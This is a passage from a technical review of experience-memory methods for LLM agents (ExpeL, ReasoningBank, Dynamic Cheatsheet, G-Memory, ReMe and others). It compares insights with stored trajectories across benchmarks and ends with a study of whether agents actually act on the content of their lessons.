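| ExpeL, with reflections added to the material for writing insights | 29% |
| ExpeL, with hand-written insights | 32% |
| ExpeL, with insights written by GPT-3.5-turbo | 32% |
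| Full ExpeL, with insights written by GPT-4 | 39% |

For the hand-written version, the researchers studied the agent's mistakes and wrote ten rules. Several concern the mechanics of the environment, such as doing one search per step, not inventing new actions, and adding a category in brackets to narrow a search. GPT-4's rules are mostly broader, such as breaking a complex question into simpler ones. GPT-4's rules did better, so concrete wording alone did not make the human rules more useful. However, the difference is seven questions, or about one and a half standard errors by the earlier rough calculation, and the two lists differ in content as well as specificity.

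The paper describes these agents as variants of ExpeL, which suggests they kept the retrieved trajectories. If so, the weaker lists contributed very little, since ExpeL scored 31% with trajectories and no insights.

More surprisingly, the success rate fell by ten points when GPT-4 received the same trajectories plus reflections, the agent's own explanations of its failures. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained hallucinations that misled GPT-4. Dixit and colleagues later found false reflections in Reflexion's logs, which is consistent with this explanation. In Reflexion, such an error affects further attempts at one task, but in ExpeL, once GPT-4 has turned it into an insight, it is included in the prompt for every later task.

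Zhao and colleagues also varied how the agent gathered its experience. Insights drawn only from the hand-written examples in the original prompt gave no advantage over ReAct. Insights from one attempt at each training task did better, and insights from attempts with retries did best. This supports using contrastive pairs, which only retries can produce, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the retries also supplied more successful trajectories.

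### Learning while the agent works

ExpeL's list stops changing when testing begins, and the method needs an environment that reports whether each training attempt succeeded. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, remove both restrictions. Their agent starts with an empty memory and receives one task after another. After each task, the system takes three steps:

1. An LLM judge reads the request, the trajectory, the final state of the web page and the agent's answer, and labels the attempt a success or a failure.
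2. The extraction model writes up to three memory items. After a success, it analyses why the attempt worked. After a failure, it looks for the cause and writes a lesson that should prevent a repeat.
3. The system adds the new items to memory, without merging or deleting any.

The same language model serves as the agent, the judge and the extraction model. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description, and a content field with the advice or reasoning. As in ExpeL, the lessons should apply across tasks, not just to particular websites or requests.

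One WebArena task asks for the date of the user's first purchase from a shop. Without memory, the agent looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. When given a memory item from an earlier task, it checked the full order history and found the right date.

On 684 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The agent without memory had the same 30-step limit, so these comparisons don't test Hajimiri and colleagues' finding that extra steps can help more than memory.

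Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether learning from failures helps, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks. The agent completed 46.5% of the tasks with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The difference is about six tasks, which is weak evidence for learning from failures.

The judge was right about 72.7% of the time, so the system could store a failed approach as a successful strategy. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating judges of different accuracy. The success rate was similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest with perfect labels. They conclude that the method is robust to the judge's errors. It may instead be that the agent depends only loosely on what the lessons contain, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

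The standard version of ReasoningBank has no contrastive pairs, because the agent attempts each task once. In an extended version, the agent attempts each task several times, and the model compares all the attempts before writing up to five items. With five attempts per shopping task and a model choosing the best one, the success rate was 55.1%, compared with 52.4% when the model wrote lessons from each attempt separately. This is a more direct test of comparison than ExpeL's, since both versions had the same number of attempts, but the gain is again only about five tasks.

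Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, use an even simpler memory: one set of notes for a whole series of questions. A generator answers question xᵢ with the notes Mᵢ in its prompt, and a curator then rewrites the notes:

yᵢ = Gen(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

Mᵢ₊₁ = Cur(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The generator and the curator are usually the same model with different instructions. The curator never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge for itself whether the generator's answer yᵢ is worth learning from. In a second version, the system first retrieves the three most similar earlier questions with their answers, and the curator updates the notes before the generator responds.

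The notes can contain program code as well as advice. Code produced the most striking result, in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a basic prompt, 19% with the new instructions but empty notes, and 99% with the notes and retrieval. Early in the series it wrote a Python program that tries all the combinations, which it then reused. Because every puzzle has the same form, the program leaves almost nothing to decide in the next one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have done the same but kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and improved only from 12% to 14%.

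The notes helped less when the questions varied. On 30 questions from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4o improved from 20% to 40%. But it reached 36.7% with the new instructions and empty notes, so the stored lessons account for only one more correct answer. On a set of engineering questions, the version without retrieval lowered GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 44.0%.

Rewriting all the notes after each question can also lose lessons, a risk that ExpeL's small operations avoid. Suzgun and colleagues saw the curator sometimes write that the previous content was preserved instead of copying it, so the next version of the notes contained that remark in place of the lessons.

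### Showing the agent fewer lessons

Like ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet shows the agent the whole memory. ReasoningBank instead represents each task description as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, finds the most similar earlier task, and gives the agent only the items from that task, at most three in the standard version. At each step, the agent must first state whether it wants to use each item.

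On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from more than one earlier task lowered the success rate. It was 39.0% without memory, 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task, 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that additional lessons bring conflicts or noise. The drop from one to four is about ten tasks, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the drop is real, ExpeL's practice of including every insight may reduce success as well as lengthen the prompt.

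Similar wording is a crude guide to which lessons a task needs. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *G-Memory*, instead record where each insight came from. Their system serves teams of LLM agents that solve a task together, and it stores every insight with the set of past tasks that support it. For a new task, it proceeds as follows:

1. Find the one or two most similar past tasks.
2. Add the tasks directly connected to them in a graph of related tasks.
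3. Retrieve every insight that has at least one of these tasks in its supporting set.
4. Let an LLM choose what is relevant to each agent's role in the team.

The system also retrieves shortened records of what the agents wrote to each other during similar tasks. For example, when a team had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, it received a record of an earlier task with an egg and a microwave. One agent had tried to put the egg in the microwave before cleaning it, and another had intervened. The objects differ, but the record shows the mistake at the point where it occurred.

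G-Memory raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 77.6% to 88.8% with GPT-4o-mini in one team framework. Here too, a wider search could lower scores. When Zhang and colleagues included tasks two connections away instead of one, the score on a set of planning games fell from 55.2% to 49.8% with Qwen-2.5-14B.

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes ReMe, a system that changes both what a lesson contains and how the agent receives it. ReMe samples eight attempts at each training task, and a model looks for patterns in the successes, causes of the failures, and differences between the two. Each lesson contains advice, a description of when to use it, keywords, a confidence score and the tools involved. An LLM judge rejects lessons that are inaccurate or not actionable, and the system removes near-duplicates.

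The system retrieves five lessons by searching their "when to use" descriptions. A model call can then reorder them, and another rewrites them as a single piece of guidance for the current task. This restores some of the detail that ExpeL's prompt removes. But in the experiments the system retrieves lessons only once, at the start of the task, so the guidance doesn't reflect anything the agent finds later.

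### Deciding which lessons to keep

ReMe also evaluates lessons differently from ExpeL. When the agent fails a new task, the system writes a lesson about the failure and lets the agent try again with it, up to three times. It stores the lesson only if a retry succeeds. Cao and colleagues found that storing lessons from every attempt often worked worse than storing them only after success, perhaps because a single failure reveals too little about its cause.

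ReMe's test is stricter than GPT-4's approval because an agent has to use the lesson and complete the task. But Bai and colleagues found that plain retries often succeed, and under ReMe's test such a success would count in favor of whatever lesson the agent had just read.

For lessons already in memory, ReMe keeps two numbers. One is f, the number of times the system has retrieved the lesson, and the other is u, the number of times this contributed to a completed task. It deletes the lesson when

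f ≥ α and u/f ≤ β

The threshold α keeps the system from judging a lesson on too little evidence, and β sets the lowest acceptable success rate. With hypothetical values of α = 5 and β = 0.3, the system would delete a lesson that it had retrieved ten times with two successes.

Unlike ExpeL's count, this ratio depends on what happens when an agent reads the lesson. By contrast, after each task G-Memory adds that task to the supporting set of every insight it used, whether the team succeeded or failed. A large set therefore shows frequent use but not necessarily any benefit.

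On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, Qwen3-8B completed an average of 15.0% of tasks without memory, 17.1% with a fixed set of ReMe lessons, and 24.7% when the system kept updating those lessons. Most of the gain therefore came from lessons added or removed during testing. Cao and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B with ReMe outperforms the larger Qwen3-14B without memory. Averaged over AppWorld and a second benchmark, the smaller model solved a slightly larger share of tasks at least once in four attempts (55.0% against 54.7%), but its average success rate was slightly lower (34.9% against 35.6%).

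The ratio u/f can mislead because it doesn't compare the agent's results with and without the lesson. Suppose a lesson raises the chance of completing a very hard kind of task from 5% to 20%. Its ratio will be about 0.2, and the system in the example above would probably delete it. If every success counts in a lesson's favour, a useless lesson retrieved for easy tasks could have a ratio of 0.8 and stay. Since the agent reads five lessons combined into one text, a success also doesn't show which of them helped.

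## Do insights raise success rates more than concrete examples do?

Whether insights raise success rates more than concrete examples do depends largely on how closely the new task resembles the old ones. An ExpeL agent reads both insights and stored trajectories. In 2023 Zhao and colleagues ran agents with only one of the two, and later experiments have made similar comparisons with newer models.

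### ExpeL with one half removed

The insights-only agent's prompt contained the full list of insights and presumably kept the hand-written examples from the ReAct prompt. The retrieval-only agent's prompt contained successful trajectories from similar training tasks but no insights. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Environment | ReAct | Insights only | Trajectories only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
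| HotpotQA | 28 | 36 | 31 | 39 |
| ALFWorld | 40 | 50 | 55 | 59 |

On WebShop the two agents were almost level, at 37% with insights and 38% with trajectories.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each environment requires. A HotpotQA agent has to interpret what it finds on Wikipedia, and general advice about doing so applies to many kinds of question. ALFWorld tasks depend on specific actions, which the agent can find in a past trajectory. WebShop requires both, since the agent has to compare products and click the right options.

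This explanation is plausible. ALFWorld has only six types of task, so a trajectory from a similar task often contains nearly the right commands with different objects, while the search results in one HotpotQA trajectory rarely help answer another question. But Zhao and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and the differences are small. Insights led by five questions on HotpotQA, and trajectories led by about seven tasks on ALFWorld. Each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance could account for either ranking. The 15-point gain from trajectories over ReAct on ALFWorld is much less likely to be due to chance.

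Adding insights to the retrieved trajectories raised the ALFWorld success rate from 54.5% to 59.0%, a gain of six tasks. When Zhao and colleagues let both agents retry their failed tasks up to three times with Reflexion, the agent with insights still led, 64.2% to 60.4%. The second result does not independently confirm the first, because the retries started from the same first attempts.

The choice of trajectories made a larger difference. When ExpeL picked successful trajectories at random instead of by similarity, its ALFWorld success rate fell from 59% to 42.5%. If that agent still received the insights, as the description suggests, it did worse than the agent with insights and no retrieved trajectories. Poorly chosen examples may therefore cancel much of the benefit of the insights.

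### ReasoningBank against trajectories and workflows

Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with two other kinds of memory on 684 WebArena tasks. Synapse stores past trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts reusable sequences of steps from successful attempts. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | No memory | Trajectories (Synapse) | Workflows (AWM) | ReasoningBank |
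|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Trajectories raised the success rate by only about one point with each model, compared with 15 points in ExpeL's ALFWorld experiment. ReasoningBank beat trajectories by more than six points with both Gemini models, and with this many tasks the gap is probably not due to chance. Its lead with Claude is less certain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 57.4% with ReasoningBank, 53.4% with trajectories and 54.0% with no memory.

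Unlike the other two systems, ReasoningBank also learns from failures, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of writing lessons. The earlier test on shopping tasks comes closer because, in one version, all three systems used only successful attempts. In that version, the agent completed 46.5% of the tasks with ReasoningBank, 44.4% with workflows and 40.6% with trajectories. ReasoningBank's lead was 11 tasks over trajectories but only four over workflows. Adding failed attempts helped ReasoningBank slightly, but it raised the trajectory agent's score by only one point and lowered the workflow agent's by two. This makes sense because an agent can copy a bad action from a failed trajectory, whereas a written lesson can warn against it.

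Ouyang and colleagues also conclude that their lessons transfer better across websites. They base this on the 29 WebArena tasks that involve several sites, where ReasoningBank beat the best alternative by an average of 4.6 points. With so few tasks, that lead was only one task with two of the models and two tasks with the third.

Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on many different websites, offers better evidence because it also scores individual steps. On websites in unfamiliar domains, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 31.9% of steps right without memory, 32.4% with trajectories and 36.6% with ReasoningBank. The share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%, so better choices at single steps had little effect on whole tasks, as in the earlier ten-step example.

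*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) reports that insights have a similar advantage over workflows. Its experiments build written insights and a tool graph from the same past attempts. A tool graph is a kind of workflow memory that organises guidance around tools. The insights gave better results in most settings. Insights from successful attempts alone did about as well, so learning from failures does not explain the advantage.

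Other experiments favour the stored attempts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares placing logs of past attempts directly in the prompt with using several systems that write lessons. On AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory, 73% with all the logs, 68% with AWM, and 65% with ACE, a system that keeps a growing playbook of lessons. A version of ACE with ground-truth information reached 76%. Selections of 16 to 64 logs brought almost no gain, so the agent needed a very long prompt to benefit from them.

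These results are compatible with ReasoningBank's, since the systems differ in how they write lessons and how many they show. All of these comparisons measure only whether the agent succeeded more often, not whether it acted on the content of its lessons.

### Reflections, facts and observations within one task

Li and Tao compared three forms of memory from earlier work on the same task:

- reflections on a whole attempt
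- atomic facts, which are short statements about the environment, such as where a configuration file is
- raw observations, which show the actions the agent has just tried from the same point, with their results

The tests of these forms covered questions about database tables (WikiSQL and WikiTQ), questions about a large network of linked facts (KGQA), and command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench). Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the actions on KGQA, and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 chose them on the other tasks. Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the reflections and facts.

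They also varied how the agent searched. It made five separate attempts, used beam search, which keeps the most promising continuations at each step, or used the tree search described earlier. The figures are percentages of tasks solved. When the agent made five separate attempts, a task counted as solved if at least one was correct.

| Search and memory | KGQA | WikiSQL | WikiTQ | Terminal-Bench |
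|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five attempts, no memory | 31.9 | 49.0 | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Five attempts, reflections | 33.3 | 58.8 | 49.0 | 25.8 |
| Five attempts, facts | 31.9 | 47.1 | 34.7 | 25.8 |
| Beam search, no memory | 7.2 | 27.5 | 26.5 | – |
| Beam search, observations | 27.5 | 39.2 | 30.6 | – |
| Tree search, no memory | 23.2 | 49.0 | 38.8 | – |
| Tree search, observations | 34.8 | 47.1 | 36.7 | – |
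| Tree search, reflections | 34.8 | 60.8 | 44.9 | – |
| Tree search, facts | – | 47.1 | 38.8 | – |

The clearest gain came from raw observations in beam search on KGQA, where the agent solved 14 more of the 69 questions. Without memory, it often proposed the same action several times, so the search had no alternatives to choose from. When it could see what it had just tried, it proposed something else. Tree search already produces more varied actions, and observations helped it only on KGQA.

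Under tree search on KGQA, observations and reflections each led to correct answers on ten questions that the basic agent had got wrong, and nine of the ten were the same. If the experiment had tested only reflections, readers would have credited the gain to the diagnosis of the failure that reflections contain, but observations, which are unprocessed records, helped just as much. On WikiSQL, however, the agent solved seven more questions with reflections than with observations.

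Facts never improved accuracy significantly, but they shortened attempts by 19% to 26% on the database and KGQA questions. On the database questions, an agent without memory almost always began its later attempts by listing the available tables. With facts, it skipped this step 70% to 77% of the time. When Li and Tao added reflections to the facts, the agent skipped it only 20% to 23% of the time and solved fewer questions than with reflections alone. The reflections contained explicit plans, which the agent followed even when the facts made a step unnecessary.

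These comparisons have two weaknesses. The benchmarks are small, and of the 19 comparisons against a no-memory baseline, only the beam-search result on KGQA is strong enough to rule out chance with much confidence. The forms also come from different sources, since a reflection covers a whole attempt and an observation covers one step. Li and Tao did not test complete past trajectories, which they considered too long for the prompt, or lessons from other tasks, so their results apply more to Reflexion than to ExpeL.

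### Lessons that cross from one kind of task to another

The case for insights is strongest when new tasks differ from the earlier ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Transfer Learning* on six coding benchmarks, from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research. At the start of each task, the agent received three memories in one of four formats, retrieved only from the other five benchmarks.

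Without memory, the agent using GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 53.4% with trajectories, 53.8% with workflows, 54.6% with summaries of single attempts, and 56.0% with insights. The scores rise steadily as the format becomes more abstract. The benchmarks have about 490 tasks in total, so the agent with insights solved roughly 13 more than the agent with trajectories and 18 more than the agent without memory.

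Much of the difference comes from Terminal-Bench, where trajectories lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 27.0% and insights raised it to 36.0%. On two of the other benchmarks, trajectories did slightly better than insights. The overall ranking is only suggestive, because the lead is just 13 tasks and Kim and colleagues compared all four formats with only one model.

A stored trajectory can mislead an agent that copies it. In one attempt from Kim and colleagues' logs, an agent working on house-price prediction called a data-encoding function with an argument that the library did not accept, and got an error. Kim and colleagues report that another agent, using this attempt as a reference for a different task, blindly followed the recorded commands and also ended with an error. An insight from the same benchmark advised the agent to inspect how the task would be evaluated and to adapt to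 changes in the library. The agent had to work out the commands itself, and in Kim and colleagues' example it completed its task.

The useful insights were mostly about how to work. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the cases in which insights turned a failure into a success, and only 5.5% involved transferring an algorithm. More often the insight described a routine, such as inspecting the code before editing it or running a quick test afterwards. In one case, an insight from a set of programming puzzles was to write a few small tests, and the agent used it to repair a bug in the Django web framework. Such advice applies to almost any coding task, which helps explain why it transfers.

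To test the effect of abstraction more directly, Kim and colleagues compared general insights with specific ones. They had a model guess the original task from each insight and treated the insights that revealed least about the task as the most general. Across three benchmarks, the average success rate was 53.4% with general insights and 52.3% with specific ones. General insights did better on all three, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

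General advice also caused some failures. Advice to test its work could make the agent overconfident after a superficial check, and a practice that had worked well on other tasks could lead it to ignore a requirement of the new one.

In an earlier test of transfer, Zhao and colleagues applied ExpeL's insights from HotpotQA to FEVER, a set of claims that the agent has to verify using Wikipedia. GPT-4 first rewrote the insights as a short paragraph of instructions, guided by a few FEVER examples. The success rate rose from 63% with ReAct to 70% with these instructions. When GPT-4 rewrote the insights without seeing the examples, the rate rose only to 65%.

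Most of the gain therefore appeared only after GPT-4 had adapted the insights to the new task. Zhao and colleagues did not test instructions written from the FEVER examples alone, so we can't tell how much the HotpotQA experience contributed. The two tasks also share a search tool. The agent retrieved no HotpotQA trajectories, so the experiment shows that insights can transfer, but not that they transfer better than examples.

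### When old experience gets in the way

In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) studied what happens when the tasks change but the memory remains. In ALFWorld, the agent first worked through 200 tasks such as "put a bowl in the fridge", and then 200 that required it to clean the object first. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, it started with a mix of tasks that involved going to objects, picking them up and opening doors, and then had to find particular objects. At the start of each task, the agent retrieved either one stored trajectory or the few insights drawn from one attempt.

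The table shows success rates on 100 test tasks of the second kind, averaged over two runs with the model Qwen-Plus. The last two columns compare an agent that had practised only the second kind with one that had practised both kinds.

| Environment and memory | No memory | Second kind only | First kind, then second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld, trajectories | 54 | 80.5 | 71.0 |
| ALFWorld, insights | 54 | 65.5 | 72.0 |
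| BabyAI, trajectories | 49 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| BabyAI, insights | 49 | 46.0 | 55.0 |

When all the experience came from the second kind of task, the trajectory agent scored 15 points higher than the insight agent on ALFWorld. Experience from the first kind of task lowered the trajectory agent's score and raised the insight agent's in both environments, but on ALFWorld this only brought the two level.

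Earlier practice at the first kind of task lowered the trajectory agent's success rate by 26 points on the harder ALFWorld tasks, which the agent could not solve without any memory. The rate rose slightly on the tasks it could already solve.

In one of the failures, the agent had to put a clean bowl in a fridge. It retrieved a trajectory in which an agent had moved a bowl without washing it. After finding its bowl on a dining table, the agent reasoned that the bowl was probably clean because the table was a clean surface. It put the bowl in the fridge unwashed, whereas the agent with insights washed it first.

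In the opposite order, from cleaning tasks to simple placing tasks, the two forms of memory gave similar results. A trajectory that includes washing still gets the object to the right place, though with one unnecessary step.

Insights can also interfere with one another. When Hu and colleagues stored each BabyAI insight separately, practice at finding objects lowered the agent's success on the earlier tasks by 10 points. The old insights were still in memory, but many near-identical pieces of search advice now competed with them for retrieval. Storing insights separately had also produced the largest gain from old experience on the new tasks, at 15 points, but this only raised the success rate from 32% to 47%, below the 49% the agent achieved with no memory.

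Repeatedly rewriting lessons can also make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. They gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 33 puzzles that it could already solve at least some of the time, and had it update its lessons as it went. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten, so the harm came mainly from repeated rewriting. In a related test on 19 puzzles, lessons that the model wrote from all the solutions together did not lower accuracy.

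Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes merged lessons from unrelated puzzles or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Newer models have the same difficulty. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory over 400 steps, its accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still better than with no memory.

### Reach across tasks and precision within one

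Experiments so far suggest that a trajectory gives more precise help with a familiar task, while an insight helps with more kinds of task. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by giving an agent the same past attempt in different forms. They built 2,391 tasks from successful attempts in WebArena, AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks. Each new task kept the procedure of an old one but could change details such as the person, file or date.

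DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 38.4% of the tasks without memory, 47.9% with a general summary of the past attempt, and 51.6% with the full trajectory. This ranking depends on how many details differ between the past task and the test task. The next table shows the gain over no memory in percentage points. A small change affects one detail, and a medium change usually affects two or three. A large change affects at least four details, or both the main object of the task and its starting state.

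| Change from the old task | General summary | Full trajectory | Note for the new task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | +18.2 | +26.9 | +29.6 |
| Small | +15.6 | +19.3 | +28.6 |
| Medium | +10.2 | +9.7 | +24.5 |
| Large | +5.3 | +2.2 | +20.1 |

The full trajectory has a clear advantage over the summary when the old task recurs unchanged. The two perform about equally when two or three things change, and the summary does slightly better when more change, although it too has lost most of its benefit by then. After a large change, the agent with the full trajectory used an outdated value, such as the wrong person or file, in 46.9% of tasks. Each summary describes one attempt, so the summaries are closer to reflections than to ExpeL's insights. However, unlike most of the other comparisons, this one bases both forms on the same experience.

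Some memories combine insights with concrete examples. In *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2025) had an agent store descriptions of useful web pages and step-by-step skills with blanks for details such as a forum's name. With the help of some human demonstrations, this raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 24.3% to 36.7%. On the forum site, the share of task templates with at least one solved task rose from 44.7% to 60.0%, so the agent was not just repeating solutions to nearly identical tasks. They did not compare these memories with full trajectories.

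The last column of the table shows a different solution, in which a model reads the old attempt, the new request and the first observation, then writes a short note. The note lists the procedure to keep, the values to look up again, the conditions for using the old attempt at all, and the checks to make. With these notes, the agent completed 62.3% of the tasks, and after a large change it used an outdated value in only 10.9% of them. Much of the trade-off therefore comes from writing the summary before the new task is known.

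Such rewriting needs a relevant earlier attempt, and Li and colleagues designed their tasks so that one usually existed. When Kim and colleagues had a model adapt memories from unrelated coding benchmarks to each new task, the success rate on three benchmarks was 60.8%, compared with 63.0% for the unmodified insights. They suspect that at the start of a task with many steps, it is hard to predict what the agent will need to know later.

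## Do agents act on what the insights say?

An agent may succeed more often after reading insights without following their advice. The extra section in its prompt might make it work more carefully, whatever the section contains. To test whether the content matters, a researcher has to keep the section and change its content.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with four agent systems in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. (The first author of ExpeL is a different Zhao.) They measure experience faithfulness, which is how much an agent's behaviour changes when the content of its experience changes. Faithfulness is separate from success, because an agent that follows a wrong lesson and fails still counts as faithful.

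### How the experiment changed the agents' experience

ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory give the agent both written lessons and records of earlier work. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the records are earlier questions with their answers. ReasoningBank gives the agent only lessons, so it shows how an agent acts without a record to copy from.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues used 13 models, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine environments include ALFWorld, WebShop, WebArena and HotpotQA, as well as fact-checking, science questions and mathematics. They tested each system on only some of these, mostly the ones its developers had used.

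One example is a question about why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia died. The ExpeL agent's prompt contains a trajectory from another question, about which of two men died first. In it, an agent searches for each man, reads his dates and gives the right answer. The prompt also contains two insights, one to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous and one to add details, such as a person's role, when a search keeps returning the wrong information.

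Zhao, Wang and colleagues changed this material in seven ways:

| Material | Change | What the agent then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Empty | Only the line that introduces the examples |
| Trajectory | Shuffle | The same steps in the wrong order, starting with the message that the answer is correct |
| Trajectory | Irrelevant | A question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, followed by searches for two mathematicians and the answer "yes" |
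| Insights | Empty | Only the line that introduces the insights |
| Insights | Corrupt | The same insights with error markers in place of some words |
| Insights | Irrelevant | General remarks, such as "Literature contains various genres and styles" |
| Insights | Filler | Rows of dots, asterisks and other symbols |

They also removed each kind of material entirely, including the introductory line. If the agent uses the content, its success rate should fall when the content becomes useless.

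### Agents with both lessons and records

When ExpeL used GPT-4o, corrupting its trajectories greatly reduced success on most tasks, while corrupting its insights had little or no consistent effect. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen3-235B-A22B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HotpotQA, for example, the Claude agent scored 53% with intact insights and between 47% and 56% with altered ones.

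Dynamic Cheatsheet gave similar results. Without proper records of earlier questions, GPT-4o did much worse, but changes to the notes often made no difference. The exceptions were two sets of difficult science and engineering questions, where the notes and the records mattered about equally.

The clearest figures come from G-Memory, in which several agents work together. Its trajectories come from a curated set of reference examples and from the agents' own earlier attempts. The table shows ALFWorld success rates in per cent.

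| Model | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Own attempts emptied | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Reference examples made irrelevant | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Insights replaced with filler | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Own attempts shuffled | 75.4 | 47.0 |

Out of 134 tasks, the Qwen agents solved one fewer when the insights were replaced with symbols, and 41 fewer when the reference examples were irrelevant. The 41-task drop is far too large to be noise.

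Zhao, Wang and colleagues repeated the ExpeL experiment with six Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Success rates rose with model size, but models of every size remained insensitive to changes in their insights. Each model wrote its own insights, so the larger ones should have had better advice to follow, though they may also have needed it less.

### Questions where neither kind mattered

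Spoiling the trajectories also made no clear difference on two other question sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which require the agent to combine several facts. The figures are the percentages of 100 questions that the ExpeL agent answered exactly right.

| Condition | 2Wiki, 32B model | MuSiQue, 32B model | 2Wiki, 14B model | MuSiQue, 14B model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intact | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
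| Trajectories: empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Trajectories: shuffle | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Trajectories: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Insights: empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Insights: corrupt | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Insights: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Insights: filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

The largest change is a gain of seven questions, and chance could account for all of the differences. Zhao, Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the models could handle these questions with what they learned in training. The table is consistent with that, but it doesn't include an agent with neither trajectories nor insights. Each row changes one kind of experience and apparently leaves the other intact, so an agent could also have relied on the kind that remained.

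### The ReasoningBank result

The same problem affects the ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet results. If the lessons and the records contain the same information, corrupting the lessons doesn't hurt the agent's performance. For example, in the Game of 24, GPT-4o's notes contained a program that solves the puzzles, and its earlier answers probably did too. ReasoningBank doesn't have this overlap.

When Zhao, Wang and colleagues removed ReasoningBank's lessons, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed fewer tasks on all four WebArena sites they tested. When they instead replaced the lessons with irrelevant remarks or symbols, its success rate hardly fell, and in some cases rose slightly. These changes also had little effect on Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

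The lessons helped, since the agent did worse without them. But symbols worked almost as well in their place, so this doesn't show that the agent learned from the lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text.

Extra reasoning could explain this, since an agent can benefit from thinking longer even without good advice. ReasoningBank instructs the agent to state at every step whether it wants to use each memory item. If that instruction stayed in the prompt, an agent shown a row of asterisks still had to consider its situation. Tests by Hajimiri and colleagues with Gemini 3 Flash provide some indirect support. The ReasoningBank agent wrote two to two and a half times as much text per task as a plain agent, even though it was limited to 10 steps and the plain agent to 15. Testing this explanation would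 require a separate experiment with the same instruction and no memory.

The benefit of lessons is also uncertain with newer models. Hajimiri and colleagues ran a plain Gemini 3 Flash agent with the same 10-step limit as ReasoningBank. Averaged over all tasks, the plain agent completed 41.4% and the ReasoningBank agent 39.3%. If the lessons do not help a model, replacing them with symbols cannot remove a benefit.

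### What an unchanged success rate can hide

Zhao, Wang and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour but mainly measure success rate, which can stay the same even when an agent acts differently. In the ALFWorld experiment by Bai and colleagues, an agent repeated failed attempts far less often when it saw its reflections, but most of its new attempts also failed, so much of this change would not show up in the success rate.

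Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel out. Suppose an agent follows its insights on every task, and they cause it to succeed on ten tasks it would have failed and fail on ten it would have completed. Replacing the insights with symbols would leave the success rate unchanged.

Even an unchanged agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time. Hajimiri and colleagues' ReasoningBank agent, run three times on the same 187 shopping tasks, solved 38.5% of them in all three runs and 53.5% in at least one. It therefore solved about 28 tasks in some runs but not others, although its overall score varied little. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of their smaller differences are real.

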